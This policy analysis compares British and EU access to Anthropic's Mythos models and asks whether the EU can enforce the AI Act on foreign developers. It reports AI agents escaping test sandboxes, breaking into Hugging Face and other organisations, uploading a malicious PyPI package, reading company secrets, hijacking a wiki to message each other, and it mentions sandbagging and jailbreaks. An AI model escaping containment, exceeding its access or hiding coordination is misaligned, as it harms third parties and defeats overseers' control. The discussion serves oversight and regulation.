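Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It did not put the model on general sale because of what the model could do in a cyberattack, and gave it instead to a dozen American technology companies and about 40 other organisations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its results on 13 April. Two days later the British government wrote to business leaders about the risks (Jimmy Farrell, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

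European agencies had far less information. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies that month, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Even the German agency had not tested the model. On 6 May the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that her office's talks with Anthropic had not led to access either, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She still referred to "our analysis of the model", which presumably drew on others' published results.

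Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May. The company then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The American order of 12 June cut off every foreign user before the two sides had agreed terms. After the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic still limited Mythos 5, the Preview's successor, to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5, three months after its release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

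On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. ENISA didn't get that version either. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026) covers the request in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

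The US had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. For Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 40 days, counting from the model's release.

### What UK AISI found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

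Such challenges test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would take about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

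Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent, so the result shows that the model can take over such a network but not how reliably. The simulated network was also easier than a real one because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

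A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to the State B regulator's question about water utilities because it includes industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment itself. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. A regulator relying on the April result would have had outdated information within about a month.

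### What each kind of access reveals

These tests don't require the model's weights. An examiner needs permission to use the model, enough computing budget for long runs, and realistic targets. Queries can also show how well a model's safeguards hold. UK AISI's staff used a program to send one chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax, and they took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

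Queries are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each attempt at a simulated network. The model was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results. There is also a risk that a model will sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and the institute separately studies whether models can recognise a test.

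The examiner also has to trust the developer about which model it is testing. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received. If ENISA tested a version with strict safeguards, its results may not hold for one with looser safeguards.

An examiner that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines. The developer then can't see the questions, which matters if they contain secret knowledge about weapons, and can't end the examination by closing an account. The examiner can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. It can also check the model's internal activity for signs that the model has recognised a test, though the methods for reading that activity are still unreliable.

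The Commission's Joint Research Centre already works this way with Chinese models whose developers have published the weights. It runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. The EU can thus examine a model from Beijing more deeply than one from San Francisco, with no authority over the Chinese data centre that trained it. It does need some chips of its own. (Safety and security are not the main focus of the centre's tests, so it may be making limited use of this advantage.)

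An examiner cannot learn from queries or weights how the developer made the model or what the developer already knew about its dangers. That requires internal records, such as training logs, unpublished test results and incident reports. On 9 September, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during tests meant to be closed. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of software that programmers download and build on. An examiner with perfect access to the weights could have learned that Mythos 5 was capable of this, but not that the upload had happened.

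Interviews with staff help an examiner interpret the records. If a log shows that a company skipped a test, the engineer who ran the project can explain why and say whether anybody objected. Staff can also mention worries that nobody wrote down. But they may forget things or repeat what the company's lawyers told them to say, so the examiner needs the records to check their answers.

It is unclear how much of this the UK AI Security Institute gets. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be true if developers describe their methods in conversation but don't hand over the documents.

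### Staff, money and legal powers

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | More than 140 in all, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| Outside experts | An advisory board | A Scientific Panel of 60 |
| Terms for specialists | Up to £145,000 a year below senior level | Yearly renewal, six years at most |
| Power to demand a model | None | Since 2 August 2026 |

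The British figure comes from the annual report of the science and technology department, DSIT (2026), which also states that UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. The European staff numbers come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds. The Next Web gives a lower figure, 36, for the team that began enforcement in August, probably because it counts a different group.

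On these numbers Britain has about two and a half times as many specialists, a smaller gap than one would expect from the difference in access. The EU can also call on its Scientific Panel, whose members are mostly academics on two-year terms. According to the European Commission, the panel advises the AI Office on how to evaluate models, and it held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. But the panel's 60 members have other jobs, so they can't replace full-time staff who spend weeks attacking one model.

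UK AISI's advantage owes a lot to administrative choices. The British government counts its specialists' pay as research spending, which lets it offer them double the usual civil service salary, and it approves posts in batches to hire faster. The institute's budget was £66 million in 2025/26 and is then £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to DSIT. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year. The UK institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, so unlike State B it could run a large model itself if a developer gave it the weights.

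UK AISI is legally part of a government department, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate of DSIT. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to legislate before the institute could compel a company to share a model.

### Why did Britain get access first?

The Decoder's explanation is that Europe had no counterpart with the expertise to work with Anthropic on the same technical level, and that the AI Office had struggled to hire. This is plausible for April, when a company with a dangerous new model would prefer testers who could find something within days, but it explains September poorly. The EU still had no equivalent of UK AISI by then, and the evaluation capacity promised in the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is not due to operate until 2027. Anthropic also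 withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, even though its examiners were no less capable than they had been in August.

Trust is hard to separate from expertise, because UK AISI earned developers' trust by testing models competently since 2023. It also reports problems to developers so that they can fix them, and several of its staff used to work for those companies. In August, the institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, which should have reduced trust if trust depended on favourable findings. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model a few weeks later, but the White House's wish to go first is a simpler explanation for that decision than a loss of trust. OpenAI, which was criticised in the same report, still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September.

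Secure handling clearly mattered in June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks as saying that the EU first had to put a framework for "secure access" in place. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems once European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. UK AISI already worked with Britain's intelligence agencies, which probably made such questions easier. But its precautions were not perfect, and after the incidents in August AISI began building new network controls and real-time monitoring for its cyber tests, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports.

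Britain's alliance with Washington may have helped in April, since Anthropic would have had less to fear from sharing a sensitive model with a close intelligence partner. After that the alliance gave Britain little protection. The June order made no exception for it, and in September an American official defended putting US tests first by saying "Because they're American companies". The White House made only a request in September, but Anthropic appears to have complied. A government that depends on voluntary access therefore needs the developer to consent and the developer's home state to tolerate it. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seemed to accept this when access returned. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that he said countries that rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

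The remaining explanation is that the EU lacked powers. Until August the Commission could not oblige Anthropic to provide anything, and the company had not put Mythos on the European market. But Britain had no powers either, so they can't have been necessary. They may still matter more to a government without a long relationship with the developer.

The September access best fits a weak form of this last explanation. It came 39 days after the Commission's powers began, and a Commission spokesman had warned in May that the Commission would "ensure" access once they did. But Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers began, and the Commission credited "constructive collaboration", not a formal demand. At most, Anthropic may have been responding to powers it expected the Commission to gain.

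Security concerns also fit the timing, because the talks about safeguards came between the offer and the access. The timing also fits a more ordinary explanation, which is that giving an EU agency the older model had become a much smaller concession than it would have been in April. By the time ENISA got access, Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, including NATO, and had a newer version that it didn't share with ENISA.

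The comparison can't fully separate these explanations, because it covers only two governments, which differed in almost every respect. UK AISI had Mythos Preview for safety testing and published its findings, while ENISA received a later model that it may use only for defence. The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act, and it does not seem to have examined Mythos itself.

### OpenAI's offer to the Commission

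In May, while Anthropic was still refusing access, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit gaps in cyber defences. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, made the offer in a letter to Brussels and said the company had begun contacting member states too. The Commission had the same staff and the same lack of enforceable powers when dealing with both companies, so its weaknesses can't fully explain why only OpenAI offered access.

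LaCasse suggests a commercial motive, since Anthropic's rivals could present themselves as more cooperative. OpenAI also had less to lose by sharing, because it planned to release its cyber models with far fewer restrictions than Anthropic placed on Mythos. The case shows that a developer's strategy affects its willingness to share, but not whether OpenAI would have been as willing to share a model it wanted to keep secret.

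*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA later received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model and got Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but by then Astra was already public. UK AISI had tested Astra beforehand, when the results could still have influenced the release. The voluntary British arrangement therefore still gave earlier access than the European one, even with the Commission's powers in force.

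### Tests that would separate the explanations

The EU's remaining gaps in security and expertise should close at different times, which will help show which has been the main obstacle to developers sharing unreleased models. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre plan to open a secure platform for testing AI by the end of 2026, and the new evaluation capacity should follow in 2027. If developers start sharing unreleased models soon after the platform opens, the main obstacle was probably security. If they wait until the EU has more examiners, expertise would be the better explanation. This comparison would require the Commission and the developers to publish when each request was made, which version the examiners received and what they could do with it.

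Showing that formal powers make a difference would take a harder case, in which a developer refuses the AI Office's voluntary request for a model but hands over the same model after a binding one. The most informative case would involve an unreleased American model that the White House wanted to keep in the United States. If the AI Office received the weights and records anyway, the EU would have obtained through law what UK AISI could not obtain through expertise in September. If the developer obeyed Washington, that would show that the EU's powers, like UK AISI's access, depend on the home state's consent.

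## Can a regulator make a foreign developer comply?

The AI Office sent its first formal demands three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. It asked for information, which costs a developer little to provide. By early December 2026 the Commission was close to opening its first investigations under the AI Act's rules for advanced models. An investigation could cost a developer much more than a request for information.

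### Two sets of break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. They had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test could reach the open internet. Staff let the evaluation continue after a second alert in June.

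Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that it checked 141,006 test runs. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet when they should have been isolated.

Both companies were testing models at the time, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. Most of the legal dispute follows from these two points.

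### From letters to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked what access outside evaluators get and what companies do with the evaluators' advice, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

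On 14 October, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the office had started enforcing the rules. She named no companies, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (both accounts are in Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The topics she listed match those of the August letters, so some of the October coverage may describe the same requests.

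OpenAI had meanwhile filed an incident report about a different case, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, although the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so a reporting duty would have had no effect before then.

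Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that both companies had replied to the requests and the Commission was still assessing their replies.

Formal proceedings can lead to a fine, but not necessarily quickly. The European Commission gave itself five years from the end of the conduct to impose one. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission then has five more years to collect the fine. It may also lose its power to order interim measures once it opens proceedings, so if it wanted a model off the market at once, it would have reason to order that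 first.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly covers the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. On his reading, the most consequential AI security incident so far probably falls outside the reporting rules. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

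One of the Commission's three possible replies is about effects. An official told Euronews that the office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has European customers. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The effects principle in international law would probably let the EU make such a rule, but it is less clear that the Act contains one. The exemption ends when a company supplies a model or starts using it, and a break-in does not count as either. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, so it does not easily cover an accidental escape.

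Another reply is that using a model inside the company can itself count as placing it on the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that this might be so and that it would judge each case separately. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, works through the legal argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. The Act covers an AI system once its provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".
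2. A model usually becomes part of such a system when the company connects it to the tools, data and permissions that make it useful to staff.
3. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service.
4. The testing exemption covers only the time before this happens.

The same recital weakens the argument, because it exempts internal use that is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. The words "in the Union" also make the argument harder to apply to a system that only staff in San Francisco use. The argument fits a coding agent that employees use every day better than it fits a model still under evaluation, as the one at Hugging Face was.

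The third reply rests on the duty to assess risks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Pistillo notes that providers of covered models must manage systemic risks over a model's whole life, including its development. This argument would work for a model that later went on sale, but less well for one that never did.

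The details of each incident may therefore matter more than the general dispute. Faisal reports that Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on the EU market, Anthropic can't rely on an exemption for testing before release. OpenAI's agents also read 956 stored secrets inside the company and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for released models and the infrastructure behind them. If the agents could reach systems that protect those models, the Commission could bring a case without deciding whether the Act covered the research model.

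Both companies could also object on grounds of timing. Their duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the break-ins they disclosed in July 2026 happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that judging case by case does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption does cover models that break out of their tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. He is right about the danger, but the danger doesn't by itself show that the exemption leaves those agents out.

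### Models that never leave the company

The answer matters beyond these incidents because developers often use their best models internally before selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and developers increasingly use unreleased models to help build the next ones. California's law explicitly covers risks from internal use, but the AI Act does not explicitly mention it.

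Pistillo separates scientific research from research aimed at products. The Act exempts a system that a company builds and uses solely for science, but product research loses its exemption once the system is in use. He distinguishes the two by borrowing from EU chemicals law, which gives special treatment to small experiments under controlled conditions. He concedes that size is a doubtful guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is huge but undeniably scientific.

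| Internal use | Covered on Pistillo's reading? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it | No | Its sole purpose is scientific research |
| A new model under test, before staff use it for work | No | The Act exempts testing before use |
| A coding agent that staff in Paris use every day | Yes | The company has put it into service in the Union |
| An agent in California that does product research for staff in Paris | Arguably | People in the Union use its output |

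If the courts required a release to customers instead, all four would fall outside the Act. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) advises companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because they keep it in-house. This is sensible while the law is unsettled, though a developer with no staff in Europe has less reason to follow the advice.

### When does it pay to comply?

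If the courts accept the Commission's reading, the developer still has to decide whether to obey. A simple calculation shows what that decision depends on. Let C be the cost of complying, F the fine, p the chance that the Commission collects it, R the developer's profit from the European market, and q the chance of a ban that wipes out that profit.

- A developer that complies keeps R − C.
- A developer that defies the order can expect (1 − q)R − pF.
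- A developer that leaves Europe gets nothing and, to keep things simple, pays nothing.

Complying therefore beats defying when C is less than pF + qR, and beats leaving when C is less than R.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €60 billion, so that the maximum fine of 3 per cent is €1.8 billion. Its European profit is €3 billion, p is 0.5 and q is 0.3. The fine and the ban then each add €0.9 billion to the expected cost of defiance, so the developer should comply if doing so costs less than €1.8 billion, which equals the maximum fine only by coincidence. If complying would cost €2 billion, the developer does best to stay in Europe and defy the regulator, because its expected profit there is €1.2 billion if it defies and €1 billion if it complies.

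| Developer | F | p | R | q | Highest cost it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European assets and customers | €1.8bn | 0.5 | €3bn | 0.3 | €1.8bn |
| The same, but no credible threat of a ban | €1.8bn | 0.5 | €3bn | 0 | €0.9bn |
| European customers but no assets within reach | €1.8bn | 0 | €3bn | 0.3 | €0.9bn |
| Neither | €1.8bn | 0 | €0 | 0.3 | €0 |

In this example, raising the chance of a ban by ten percentage points is worth €300 million to the Commission, and raising the chance of collecting the fine by ten points is worth €180 million. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. Formally, however, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market. But if developers share his doubts about whether it would do so, q is low and the Commission loses much of its leverage.

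The first limit is probably too high in practice. The Commission may impose less than the maximum fine, and it can't punish breaches it doesn't discover. If the Commission had an even chance of learning about a breach like the wiki takeover, a developer in the first row would accept a cost of only €0.9 billion. Complying also costs more than staff and software, because test records that a company gives the Commission might later help someone suing the company in California.

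### Clearview AI and DeepSeek

Clearview AI fits the bottom row of the table. The American company collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells facial recognition to police forces. The data-protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in their countries. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of the €95.7 million total. It argued that it had no place of business and no customers in the EU.

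Britain's case has gone differently because Clearview fought it in court. The Information Commissioner fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022, and a tribunal overturned the fine the next year. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that British data-protection law applies to Clearview and sent the case back. Even if Clearview finally loses, Britain would still have the problem of collecting the money.

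European regulators have looked for other people to hold responsible. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was considering whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria that also targets the company's managers. Even if a company stays out of Europe, its managers may want to visit, and a state can arrest a person on its own territory, as Turkey did with the officer of the Lotus. Sweden's regulator acted against a user instead. In 2021 it fined the Swedish police for using Clearview, and it did not need the company's cooperation to do so.

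DeepSeek is a less clear case. Italy's data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) found the ban still in force a year on, and the authority does not seem to have lifted it since. According to the study, DeepSeek eventually took meaningful remedial steps, but its response in Europe was reluctant and reactive. The study attributes this to differences in regulators' leverage, in the means of holding the company accountable and in market incentives.

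DeepSeek did give way to another Italian authority, the competition regulator, which opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. The regulator had closed the case by January 2026, after DeepSeek made binding promises to improve the warnings. This is more consistent with a company weighing the cost of compliance against its Italian revenue than with a general refusal to recognise European law. Adding a few lines of text costs almost nothing, while changing how the company handles personal data could cost a good deal, and Italian users of a free app bring in little money.

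Both cases concern personal data and involve smaller fines than the AI Act allows. They are better evidence about companies with little to lose in Europe than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Have Chinese developers accepted any duties?

A few foreign developers have accepted a little oversight. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, even one that releases its weights for free, to publish a summary of its training data. This is probably one of the easiest duties in the Act to meet, so it is a good test of whether a developer accepts the law at all.

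When enforcement began, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin searched for these summaries. Their report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), says MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary they could find. It names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among the companies without one, and singles out Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a model that should interest the AI Office. The researchers may have missed some summaries, because companies often publish them in obscure places. American developers also fell short. OpenAI had a summary for one version of GPT-5.6 but not for another. Most of the summaries scored a C for transparency.

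About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content by early August. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, found no Chinese model developer among the signatories; the only Chinese company it names is the computer maker Lenovo. According to the commentary, signing could help Chinese developers sell in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their model weights, while staying out could mean higher compliance costs and no say in the rules.

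European customers may change this calculation. According to the same commentary, Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A developer that sells support and cloud services to Siemens has European profit to protect, unlike one that only publishes weights, and the Commission can visit Siemens's offices. If large customers insisted on the required documents, Alibaba would have a commercial reason to write them that Moonshot may lack. For now, most of the evidence is of non-compliance with a duty that is easy to meet, and the AI Office does not seem to have punished anyone for it.

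### Pressure from Washington

The home government can make defiance less risky for the developer, without contacting it, by making enforcement more damaging for the regulator. The Trump administration has repeatedly tried this with European digital rules.

In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs and other measures against governments that impose unfair taxes, fines or rules on American technology companies. That August he threatened to raise tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers discriminatory and to limit exports of American chips to them. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September, he threatened a trade investigation to cancel out the penalty. In December 2025, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, his trade office named European companies that the United States might restrict in return, including SAP, Spotify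 and the French AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the country over what it called censorship of Americans. One was Thierry Breton, who had championed the EU's law on online platforms as a commissioner.

Most of these measures concerned competition and online speech rather than the AI Act. On AI, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Politico report that Washington opposes international regulation because it fears it would harm innovation, and that Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the EU's rules anyway. The United States seems to have made no public threat over the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Washington would find it awkward to call European questions about these incidents unfair, because the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies on 14 October, according to Axios reporting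 cited by Bot Mutiny.

The tariff threats are coercion in Krasner's sense. Before them, the EU could fine an American company and keep its normal trade with the United States. Now it must give up some enforcement or some trade, and it is worse off either way. Because the threats are aimed at the EU's authority over its own market, they raise a question of Westphalian sovereignty. The travel bans look more like punishment, since Breton can't undo what he did in office. But they may still act as a threat to officials now deciding on a fine.

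Signing an agreement would not necessarily make this a contract in Krasner's sense. In August 2025 the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trade in which the EU accepted American tariffs of 15 per cent on most of its exports, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU signed because the alternative was higher tariffs, but it was still worse off than before the dispute, which fits Krasner's description of "go it alone" power. American officials could reply that Europe started the dispute, because fines based on worldwide turnover also take money that companies earned in the United States. That is a fair complaint about the size of the fines, but it is a weaker objection to the rules themselves, which apply to what companies sell in Europe.

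Such pressure works by lowering p and q. If developers came to believe that the Commission would hesitate to collect a fine or impose a ban, p might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and q from 0.3 to 0.1. The developer in the first row of the table would then accept a cost of only €660 million instead of €1.8 billion, even though the law hadn't changed. It is hard to tell how far this has happened, because a fine that officials quietly reduced or never proposed would leave little public trace. The Commission hasn't simply given in, since it fined Google and X despite earlier threats.

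### What the first cases could establish

The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the dispute over the Act's reach, but only if the Commission fines OpenAI for the conduct of its unreleased research model. If the EU's Court of Justice upheld that fine, the ruling would establish that some internal models fall under the Act. A fine for weak security around released models would be easier to defend but would leave that question open.

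Replies to letters take little effort to write, so they aren't enough to show that a regulator can make a developer comply. Better evidence would be an American developer changing how it isolates its tests in the United States, or delaying a profitable training run, because the Commission required it to. The Commission would have to publish what it asked for and what the company changed. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether the order caused the changes or the company would have made them anyway after an embarrassing break-in.

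For developers without a European presence, the AI Office could start with the missing training-data summaries. It could formally request one from Moonshot and, if the company ignored the request, ask European businesses that host or resell Kimi models to stop until Moonshot published it. Moonshot might then comply to keep its access to European customers, even though the threat of a fine that could not be collected would not have persuaded it.

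American pressure will be easiest to detect if the Commission has similar cases against companies from different countries. Suppose it found the same breach at OpenAI and Mistral, and the US government threatened tariffs over the OpenAI case. If the Commission then fined only Mistral, or settled with OpenAI on much more lenient terms, coercion would be the most likely explanation.
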